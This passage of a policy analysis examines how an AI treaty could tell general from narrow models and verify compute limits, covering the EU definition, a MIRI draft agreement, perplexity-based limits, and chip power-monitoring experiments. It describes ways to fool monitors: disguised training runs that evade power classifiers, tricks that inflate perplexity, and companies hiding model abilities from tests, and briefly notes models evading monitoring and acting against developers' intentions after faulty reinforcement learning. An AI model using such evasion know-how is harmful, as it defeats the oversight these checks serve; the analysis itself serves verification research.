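Satellites might help with the first row, by estimating the size and power supply of a data centre, but not with the rest. A driving company's fleet of cars with cameras on the roof is visible to the public, but it shows only that somebody is working on a driving model. The same company could also be training a language model. Ten trillion tokens of text take up about 40 terabytes, which fits on a couple of large hard drives, so outsiders are unlikely to notice the data arriving.

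Supervised access to the data is the best of these checks, but it has to cover nearly all of the data. Coverage of 90 percent seems feasible for a leading model, but in this example it would leave a trillion items unchecked. If they were all text, the driving company could use them to train a separate language model of the same size with 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the compute Meta used to train the smallest version of its LLaMA model in 2023. That version of LLaMA was certainly general, though weak by present standards.

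High test scores in law, chemistry and programming show that a model is general, but low scores may only mean that its owner trained it to refuse or to fail. An overall score can also hide whether a model is narrow or general. Epoch AI's index puts the general capability of different models on one scale, but a model that is mediocre at everything could get the same middling score as one that is superb at a few things.

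### The European definition

The European Union already combines two of these markers. Its AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. That definition is hard to apply, so in July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with a simpler first test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can either generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose that figure because training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute.

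This test sorts the two imaginary models correctly. Both are over 10^23, but only one produces language.

The guidelines also describe models that the Commission would exclude even though they are well over the computation figure. Models that only play chess or video games, or only simulate the weather, fail the output test. A model that only transcribes speech passes both tests because it produces text, but the Commission excludes it because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. Conversely, a model that fails one of the tests can still count if it is exceptionally general.

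The Commission uses computation and type of output as a shortcut, and goes back to ability when the result is absurd. This works for a regulator because companies that want to sell in Europe have to answer its questions, and it can correct a mistake later. A state checking a rival's secret project would have only the shortcut, and might not be able to use the output part, because nobody can see what type of output a model produces until someone runs it.

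The output test's boundary between narrow and general systems is also debatable. Models that predict the structures of biological molecules would normally not meet the Commission's first test, because they produce neither language nor pictures, but the *International AI Safety Report* counts them as general.

### Limits by size, with exceptions

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Their draft agreement would monitor training runs from 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. It sorts systems by size first and by generality only afterwards, so most narrow systems would be exempt because they are small.

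Scher and colleagues chose low limits because, they admit, nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, was trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10^24, so the ban begins only a little below the training compute of models that anyone can already download. MIRI's *Summary* adds that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP.

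The drafters tried to prevent the obvious disputes about the count. A version of the text is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its *Article II* counts any process that optimises a model's parameters as training, so a developer can't exempt a run by calling it "fine-tuning" or "self-play". A stricter limit applies to further training of existing models. The article also converts operations to a standard number format, unless the raw total is higher, so that switching to less precise arithmetic doesn't make a run look smaller.

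Both of the imaginary models, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, fall in the monitored band. Under *Article IV*, their developers would have to report the run before it began, hand over the training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. The inspectors would approve in advance small changes that the developer could make during the run. They could also ask for copies of the partly trained model and stop the run if the model's abilities worried them. In this version, silence for 30 days normally counts as approval, whereas the version that MIRI summarises requires both American and Chinese inspectors at the site to agree.

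At this point the driving model gets better treatment, because the governing council can vote by a two-thirds majority to make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. An exception can allow a run above 10^24 under supervision, or create a presumption that runs in the middle band will be approved. The inspectors would already have the code and the data, so they could probably tell a driving model from a language model easily. This makes the exception quite different from a functionally related observable difference (FROD), since nobody could see from a distance that the driving model qualified for it.

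A separate article restricts research, and it depends more heavily on the distinction between narrow and general systems. It covers methods for training general-purpose systems that would make them much more capable or much cheaper to train, and it expressly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation. But the two imaginary companies might well use the same kind of neural network. If an engineer at the driving company found a way to train it with half the computation, the method would probably work for language too, so it is hard to say whether the article restricts or permits that research.

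Discoveries like that would also make the limits less effective. Epoch AI combines its capability index with data on training computation to estimate how much progress comes from better software. If better software halved the computation needed each year, the council would have to lower the 10^24 threshold to below 4.8 × 10^23 in a little over a year to keep banning models of the same ability. The driving model would then need an exception. According to MIRI's summary, the draft lets the technical body update the thresholds, subject to a veto, and lets that body's director make emergency changes lasting up to thirty days. But each reduction would catch more narrow systems, so the exceptions would matter more over time.

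### Assumed to aim at superintelligence

The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so under *Article II* the parties will presume that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits on training aims at superintelligence.

This resembles SALT II's type rule for bombers. Both rules replace a hard question with an easier one and resolve doubt against the owner. A government that secretly trained a model with 10^25 FLOP couldn't defend itself by saying the model only forecasts the weather.

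However, the draft's presumption is about what the developer wanted, whereas the bomber rule was about what an aircraft could do. Assuming the worst removes the need to observe intentions, but it also leaves the developer with no visible feature to point to in reply. A Soviet tanker crew could have shown a satellite that the bomb bay was gone, while the weather forecasters are protected only if they asked permission first.

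The European Union's AI Act takes a milder version of the same approach. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties, but its developer may argue that the model doesn't pose the risks the law is meant to address.

The two agreements differ much more in their penalties. A harmless aircraft that counted as a bomber used up one place under SALT II's ceiling. Under the MIRI draft, credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence can lead to sanctions and, as a last resort, to cyber or military attack. Suppose a weather agency planned a run of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, which it didn't need to report, and overran by 15 percent, to just over 10^22. On a literal reading, the agency would have exceeded the reporting limit without authorisation, and the other parties would have to assume that it was trying to build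 a superintelligence.

Presumably no government would bomb a weather agency over this, and the draft has procedures for settling disputes first. Still, a presumption this strong suits a flagrant violation of the 10^24 ban much better than a clerical mistake at the bottom of the monitored band. The bomber rule could be crude because a mistake did little harm.

### How well does it predict text?

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested measuring the model itself instead of the computation that went into it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text.

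A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token. The tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averages this over a large amount of text. The result is the *loss*. Perplexity puts the loss on another scale, and equals e raised to the power of the loss if the logarithms are natural ones. Lower values of both mean better predictions. If a model gives the right tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3, or about 0.92. Its perplexity is about 2.5, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between two and a half equally likely options.

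According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the scores OpenAI published for its own models put the logarithm of perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

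Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

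One clear advantage of perplexity over a computation limit is that it accounts for better methods, which now matters a good deal. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases far less. These included models that were the most capable in the world when they came out. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that would have missed most of these Claude models.

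Perplexity is less obviously a marker of generality. A driving model has no perplexity score because it doesn't predict text. A language model trained only on medical notes would do badly on a broad sample of writing, so low perplexity on such a sample suggests that a language model has wide knowledge. But OpenAI's proposal is mainly a way to rank general models by strength, and a treaty would still need another way to decide which models to rank.

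### Kaplan's reply

Four days after Altman and Brockman's post, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

The first is that loss measures only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. After that, developers use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good attempts. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a perplexity limit would stop GPT-4.5 first, although o3 is more capable, with a score of 149 to GPT-4.5's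 137.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until the end of 2025, including models that were far better at programming and mathematics.

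The second drawback Kaplan gives is that a laboratory could easily make its model's loss look worse, for example by changing how it trains the model, without making the model any weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that never uses the letter Z and so assigns zero probability to every token that contains one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's perplexity is infinite and it satisfies any limit, though it may be highly capable in every other way.

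An auditor would spot that trick at once, but others are harder to judge. Mowshowitz notes that scores depend on the *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens. If it cuts longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict and the score per token gets worse. An auditor can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead. No correction is as simple if a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once, or picks data that happens to hurt the score. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training methods and the data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. By then the auditors would know most of what a rival would want to steal. The score alone reveals much less, although Pachocki says that publishing even that gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

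Third, limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several, alongside a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The other three measures are closer to what people fear, but they are harder for an outsider to observe. A company could also hide a model's abilities from the tests, much as it could deliberately worsen the model's perplexity.

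Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, as long as a reasonable third party judges it. They think a limit would slow development even if it was incomplete, that companies would probably get caught if they cheated badly, and that the rules could improve over time. This is persuasive for a few American companies that broadly want the arrangement to work, but much less so for governments that expect each other to cheat. Under a treaty, there might be no time to correct another violation after the first poorly hidden one.

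### Narrow systems built from general ones

A narrow system is often the same kind of object as a general one, although the discussion so far assumes that they differ. In 2024 the robotaxi company Waymo described EMMA, a research model it had built on Google's general model Gemini. EMMA plans a car's path from camera images and writes the path out as text. Its job is narrow, but its computation, most of its training data and its type of output are those of a language model.

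SALT II's rule for tankers depended on whether the aircraft had been built from a bomber, so the American KC-135 needed no FRODs and the converted Soviet bombers did. Under a similar rule for AI, a driving model trained from scratch on road recordings would be permitted, but one built from a general model would count as general until its owner showed that its other abilities were gone. That would be hard to show, because training a model to do only one job may just stop it from using its other abilities, like a software lock on a bomb release, and someone with the weights might be able to restore those abilities.

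The MIRI draft reduces the problem by letting people keep using existing models. A hospital could keep its X-ray assistant even if the underlying model was general. But the exceptions for new training could become a loophole. If the council let a car company exceed 10^24 FLOP for a self-driving system, and the company built it the way Waymo built EMMA, the council would have authorised a new general model that could also drive. To prevent this, inspectors would have to insist that the company train only on road data, which might make the car drive worse.

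A developer can partly solve this problem by having a general model produce thousands of examples of one task and then training a smaller model on them from scratch. If the examples contain only driving, the smaller model should know little else. It would be more like the KC-135, though inspectors would still have to check the examples to be sure.

### Narrow and dangerous

A cap on general systems also misses narrow ones that can do great harm, such as the imaginary targeting drone, whose model uses far too little computation to fall under MIRI's monitoring. The Biden administration recognized the same problem in biology, and its 2023 order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP for most models but 10^23, a thousand times lower, for those trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so we don't know how well the distinction would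 have worked over time. But the order showed that a government can apply stricter rules to a narrow system based on the type of data it was trained on, at least when the government can ask the developer what the data is.

This objection doesn't defeat Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, because it is meant to prevent superintelligence. Governments more worried about drones or engineered viruses would want a different agreement, with limits tied to AI skills in those areas. They might prefer to leave general chatbots unrestricted.

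The narrow skill that matters most for superintelligence is AI research. A system that did nothing else would have a narrow job, but it would have to read papers and write code, so it would count as general by most of these markers. But Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That model would never have crossed its perplexity limit, and the resulting researcher could then help design the next model.

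## Can an outsider tell what AI chips are doing from their power use?

To check a cap on training runs, a monitor has to find out whether chips are training a model or only running one, which is a simpler question than a cap on general systems raises. A photograph of the building can't show which job the chips are doing, because both can run on identical hardware. Power use might, because a chip has to draw current to calculate. Researchers use the term *workload classification* for working out what kind of job a chip is running from measurements of the chip, without reading the data or the model. In 2026 several teams tested it, mostly on one chip at a time.

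### The rhythm of training

Training repeats a three-step cycle. In the *forward pass*, the model processes a batch of examples and makes predictions. In the *backward pass*, the training program works back through the network and calculates how each weight should change. The *weight update* then applies those changes. Inference needs only the forward pass.

The forward and backward passes both keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy, though the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The weight update involves little arithmetic but moves a lot of data to and from memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly.

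In a large run, the chips also have to stop to combine their results. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for protecting the electricity grid from these pauses, gives the example of an H100 whose power falls by 80 percent within milliseconds. Thousands of chips pause together, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs in which the time between swings ranged from one second to tens of seconds.

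Power use is usually less regular during inference than during training. A chatbot first reads the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates its answer one token at a time, which depends more on memory speed. A busy service handles many users whose requests start and finish at different moments, so their patterns blur together. But an overnight job that runs a model on a million similar documents could be about as regular as training.

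### A clamp around one chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100, to pick up the magnetic field that the current produces. They made 930 five-second recordings at ten million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 language models with between 4 and 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three versions of training, and 25 non-AI jobs such as sorting numbers or sitting idle.

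They then trained a classifier to detect whether the chip was doing AI work and, if so, whether it was training or inference. The classifier used the shape of the signal, not its overall strength. It was right 97 percent of the time on models that were not in its training data, compared with 55 percent for always answering "training".

Most of the useful information was in fairly slow changes in power use. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the readings to 38,000 a second, the classifier was still right about 95 percent of the time. A slower instrument would presumably reveal less confidential information about a model, which matters because other researchers have used physical measurements of chips to recover a model's structure and even its weights.

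The 97 percent figure is limited because the models in the test only read prompts during inference and never generated text. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, later ran Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on his own recordings from an H200. One labelled every recording of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4 percent of the time, but it missed a training run that Kimpson had hidden beside inference. This was a hard test because his model was much smaller and his equipment was different, but an inspector's equipment and workloads would also differ from the laboratory's.

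Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training that they had disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it only on the other three, so that the disguise was new to it. It detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the hardest. An extra rule raised that to at least 98 percent, but they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so it may not work against a new one. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

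### Nine kinds of chip

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used chips' built-in sensors to collect nine readings every second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop's graphics chip to the B200, a data-centre chip newer than the H200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They disguised nearly half of the training runs.

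The classifier only distinguished training from other uses of a chip. Given 30 seconds of readings, it was right 98.2 percent of the time. It correctly identified 98.9 percent of the training (its *recall*) and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else as training.

The classifier needed to use how the readings changed over time, because a snapshot of how hard the chip was working would not have been enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 set-ups that involved no training and compared how much arithmetic each did per byte moved to or from memory. About 35 percent fell within the range for training.

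When trained on a single type of laptop or gaming chip, the classifier often scored below 50 percent on data-centre chips, which is worse than chance. But when trained on eight types and tested on the ninth, it was right more than 99 percent of the time, whichever type was left out. A treaty body could therefore probably manage with one classifier if it had samples from a wide range of chips. Those samples would need to include chips from makers other than Nvidia, since Google, Amazon and Huawei all make AI chips that Rahman and Tajdari did not test.

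When disguises were not in its training data, the classifier caught about 92 percent of AI training on average. The worst result was 43 percent, against an evader who had studied the internals of an earlier version of the classifier. Disguised jobs that used several chips were much easier to catch, at 99.6 percent or better, because the traffic between chips gave extra clues. This is encouraging because any run big enough to worry about needs many chips, but the largest test used only eight.

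Neither team's ordinary training jobs included reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap because developers now rely heavily on it, and its power signal may look quite different from that of the training in these experiments. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and those attempts are inference.

### Whose sensor?

The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used pass through software that the chip's owner controls. A dishonest owner could replace them with readings from a permitted job, and no classifier would detect the swap. The 98.2 percent figure therefore applies to a treaty only if tamper-resistant features on the chips protect the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores what an inspector could learn without trusting the chip or the computer around it. Its timing and memory tests give statistical signs that a chip is busy,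 even without protected sensors.

An inspector's own clamp avoids the problem, but someone has to install it on the power cables and make sure nobody tampers with it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would probably need to monitor the site continuously. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that owners could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip measurements until researchers do substantially more work on them.

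### Ten real alarms and thirty false ones

An error rate of 3 percent sounds small, but its effect depends on how many of the chips are training. Suppose an inspector takes one 30-second reading from each of 1,000 chips, of which 10 are secretly training, and the classifier performs as it did for Rahman and Tajdari:

| | Chips | Calculation | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | 10 × 98.9% | About 10 |
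| Doing something else | 990 | 990 × 3.06% | About 30 |

Three out of four alarms would be false. If 900 of the chips were training instead, there would be about 890 true alarms and 3 false ones. False alarms are therefore the biggest problem when a small training run is hidden in a large data centre that does mostly permitted work. A run that uses the whole data centre is much easier to recognise.

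Continuous monitoring makes false alarms a bigger problem. A day contains 2,880 periods of 30 seconds, so at the same error rate the 990 compliant chips would produce about 87,000 false alarms a day.

The inspector could reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms from the same chip. If the errors were independent, a chip that wasn't training would set off three alarms in a row with a probability of 0.0306³, or about 3 in 100,000. The inspector would expect to wrongly flag 0.03 of the 990 chips that weren't training and still catch 9.7 of the 10 that were.

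But the errors are often not independent. If a permitted job's power use has a rhythm like training's, it will probably have the same rhythm 30 seconds later, and the same 30 chips could set off alarms all day. Repeated readings help when the errors come from noise or passing events, but they don't help much when a permitted job consistently resembles training, or when somebody has made training consistently resemble a permitted job. In those cases the inspector needs another kind of evidence, such as readings from a different sensor or an explanation from the owner.

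### One meter for a whole building

Putting a clamp on every chip in a large data centre would be a huge job. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether one meter on the building's power supply would be enough. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated one. They adapted their model of training from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which studied how data centres affect the grid, but had to invent their own model of inference.

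In each simulation, one main job accounted for 90 percent of the peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The main job was either training or inference, and the detector had to tell which by looking for a rhythm of roughly one cycle a second.

Real training doesn't keep perfect time, because chips overheat or slow down and the others have to wait for them. A test that looked for one fixed frequency caught 98 percent of the runs that kept a steady rhythm but only 23 percent of those with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues instead borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. They cut five minutes of readings into short overlapping frames and measured how strongly each frequency stood out in each frame. They then looked for the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

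score = (total strength along the path − total size of its jumps in frequency) ÷ number of frames

Training produces a strong line that drifts slowly, so a path can follow it without large jumps. Inference produces scattered bright spots, and a path connecting them would need large jumps, which the method penalizes. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training, even when the rhythm drifted a lot.

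The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, the high and low parts of a one-second cycle cancel out, and detection falls to about a third. A meter that meets these requirements is still modest compared with the one Gargiulo and Kulp used.

Some real training runs may cycle too slowly for the current detector. Kimpson and colleagues searched for cycles lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, while some of the H100 jobs in the grid literature had cycles of tens of seconds. They say an inspector could widen the search by using longer frames, but their detection rates don't cover longer frames.

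Most of the eight simulated disguises hardly affected the detector. The most effective one hid 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but in a small experiment, using it took 93 percent more computation to get an equally good model. A full day of monitoring caught 87 percent of the runs that used this disguise, with roughly one false alarm per thousand days. But for nearly all of the runs that escaped, evidence was not building up over time, so running this test for longer would not have caught them.

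The detector responds to any steady cycle, and Kimpson and colleagues list several innocent causes, including large batches of inference, servers that only read prompts, and the chips' own power controls. An agreement might also permit small training runs, so finding a training rhythm would not necessarily show a violation.

Honest owners may also remove the signal for ordinary commercial reasons. Sudden swings in demand can destabilise the grid, and *EasyRider* reports that some new data-centre projects have failed to get approval because of them. Its prototype smooths the power draw of each rack of chips, so that an 80 percent drop reaches the grid gradually, over tens of seconds. A meter on the building's supply would then be useless for this purpose, and the inspector would need one between the smoothing equipment and the chips, which in this design means inside the rack. As with SALT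 II's missile silos, leaving room for the meter in new designs would be much cheaper than adding it later.

### Checking a declaration

Kimpson's single-chip experiment used a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The owner declares what a chip will do, and the inspector records the chip doing it. A computer model learns the patterns in those recordings and flags anything that doesn't fit them, so doubtful cases count against the owner, as they did under SALT II's type rule.

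Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. A monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden in this work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm result is weaker than it looks, because the chip ran inference for only 28 minutes of those 8.8 hours and was idle the rest of the time. There were no false alarms during inference, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as six an hour per chip, or six thousand an hour across a thousand chips.

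Kimpson found that the original recordings are the monitor's weak point. A model he fitted to a few minutes of text generation from one day wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. When he left idling out of the recordings, the monitor raised an alarm for practically all of the idle time. An inspector would at least notice that, but if some training gets into the recordings, the monitor may accept training as normal and appear to work perfectly. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and occasionally test the monitor with work it should flag.

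A commercial data centre runs many models and replaces them often, so its owner would have to declare far more than three kinds of work. Kimpson didn't test the method under those conditions.

An alarm from this monitor means that the chips are doing undeclared work, not necessarily that they are training a model. The monitor was in alarm more than 99 percent of the time during ordinary non-AI work. It also flagged a run that did all the computation for training but discarded every weight update, so the model learned nothing. Under an agreement that requires owners to declare everything, these alarms are correct, but the inspector would still have to find out what had happened.

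### How much computation?

To enforce a limit in FLOP, a monitor also needs to know how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone are a poor guide to this because the energy used per operation varies so much. On an Nvidia A100 it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25, mainly because arithmetic in less precise number formats takes less energy.

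Even if the inspector knows the format of the declared work, the cost of each operation can vary between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The inspector has to accept any energy total that the declared work could explain, which leaves room for something else:

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty about the declared work's energy + uncertainty about overheads) ÷ energy per hidden operation

In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity. The energy used by each declared operation is uncertain by 1.09 picojoules, and a hidden operation might need only 0.51, so each declared operation could conceal about 2.1 hidden ones. The hidden work could therefore amount to 0.42 × 2.1, or about 90 percent of the chip's capacity. Uncertainty about overheads, such as the power a chip draws when idle, adds another 26 percentage points, for a total of 116 percent. The total can exceed 100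 percent because the hidden work might use a faster number format than the one in which Kimpson and colleagues measure capacity.

This upper limit assumes everything favours the cheat at once. In an actual test on the chip, researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of its capacity. The upper limit falls to 0.059 if the inspector can also rerun the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed, and can make strong assumptions about the hidden work and the overheads. But inspectors currently have no practical way to confirm the clock speed, so they can't rely on the 0.059 figure today.

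Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy will always help expose training, because training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. That is a physical constraint, but an inspector doesn't usually know the number of tokens, and a chip doing inference on three times as many could use just as much energy. The classifiers do better because they use the pattern of power use over time. However, a training run's pattern can look the same whether the run stops at 10^23 FLOP or continues to 10^25.

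Even without a power meter, an inspector who knows the number of chips can calculate the most computation they could have done. At about 10^15 operations a second each, 1,000 H100s could do at most 8.6 × 10^23 operations in ten days. If reliable workload classification showed that the chips were used for training on only two of those days, the maximum for training would fall to 1.7 × 10^23.

### From the electricity grid

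All of these sensors need the owner's cooperation. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) looked at what electricity companies could detect from outside the building. He considered groups of 16 H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. He estimated that such a group would draw about 26 kilowatts, including cooling, as much as 20 American households.

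Most businesses use much more power by day than by night, but a training site would run around the clock. In one sample of 796 buildings that drew at least 50 kilowatts on average, only six had a load nearly that steady. Electricity companies have found hidden loads of this size before. A utility in British Columbia used its meters to look for cannabis growers who were stealing power, and cut the annual theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that the growers' sites drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each.

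A steady power load is a reason to visit a building, but it doesn't show what is inside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that hospitals, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges also use power continuously. Most American business meters record only every 15 minutes or every hour, which is far too infrequent to show the repeated rises and falls in power use during training.

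The method also fails if the chips are inside a factory or other large site whose own power use hides theirs. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites are big enough to hide 16 chips each. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 of these sites, and inspectors visiting sites at random could expect to find at least one of them within two years with fewer than 3,000 visits a year. (American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000.) A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 sites, raising the required visits to about 24,000 a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP, where Scher and colleagues' ban begins, would need only two, and by the same arithmetic inspectors would have to make about 90,000 visits a year.

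Parshall assumes that the government trusts the readings, which makes sense when it is looking for lawbreakers at home. A rival state would have to ask the other side's electricity companies for data, because satellites can photograph a power station but can't read the meters on a neighbourhood's power lines. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this need for cooperation limits the method's use between adversaries.

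### Purpose and generality

None of these experiments tested whether power use can distinguish a military model from a civilian one. A hospital and an army running the same model on the same chips would produce much the same kind of signal. The small targeting model in the earlier example would need about an hour of training on one H100, and a clamp on that chip could at best show that someone had trained a model on it.

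The experiments also provide little evidence about whether power use can reveal how general a model is. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only language models. Rahman and Tajdari tested a wider variety, including narrow image classifiers and a speech-transcription model, but they put all training under one label and all inference under another. Some narrow models may have a recognisable pattern of power use, but nobody in these studies tried to tell from the current whether the data were images or text.

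The power signal also shows what a chip is doing at the moment, whereas a functionally related observable difference (FROD) shows what a machine is able to do. A chip can switch from inference to training without any change to its hardware. Monitoring power is therefore more like enforcing the ABM Treaty's ban on tests, which depended on catching a forbidden act while it was happening. But the United States could track a Soviet missile test from far away, while the pattern of power use during training is clear only with a meter close to the chips.

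## Can chips be built so that they do only the permitted work?

If a chip could not train a model, nobody would need to monitor its power use. A chip's circuits cannot change after it leaves the factory, so no software update can add arithmetic units that the designers left out. The closest AI equivalent of an aircraft without a bomb bay would therefore be a chip that lacks something needed for training but not for inference.

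### What each job needs from a chip

The four quantities that matter most are how fast a chip does arithmetic, how much data its memory holds, how fast data moves between the memory and the arithmetic circuits (the *memory bandwidth*), and how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips.

A language model with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 gigabytes, which fits easily in an H100's memory. The chip reads memory at about 3.35 terabytes a second and does about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second. To generate one token, it has to read every weight, which takes 2.4 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes only 0.008 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

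When the same chip reads a prompt of 2,000 tokens, it processes them together. It still needs to read the weights only once, but it does 2,000 times as much arithmetic, which takes 16 milliseconds. Arithmetic is now the limit. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, express this as a formula for each step:

time = the larger of (arithmetic time, memory time) + time spent waiting for other chips

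Training is more like reading a prompt, because the chip works through many tokens at once. Training also needs more memory. A common method keeps about 16 bytes per weight, for the weights, their corrections and running averages. For this model that comes to 128 gigabytes, more than one H100 can hold.

| | Training | Reading a prompt | Generating text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Heavy | Heavy | Light, unless many users share the chip |
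| Memory size | Weights, corrections, averages and intermediate results | Weights and the conversation | Weights and every user's conversation |
| Memory bandwidth | Rarely the main limit | Rarely the main limit | Usually the main limit |
| Links between chips | Large transfers at every step | Depends on how the model is split | Small transfers, but with very short delays |

Large services also need a lot of memory to generate text. Davies and colleagues calculate that serving 32 long conversations with a model of 405 billion parameters takes at least 881 gigabytes, of which 504 hold the conversations. A memory limit alone would therefore hamper inference as well as training. A limit on arithmetic speed would be a better candidate, because generating text for a few people uses little of a chip's arithmetic capacity.

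### A chip for generating text

Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, argue for chips with much less arithmetic capacity and much more ordinary memory. They calculate that an H100 generating text with a conventional model needs about 148 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Small organisations have far fewer users, so they pay for arithmetic capacity they don't use.

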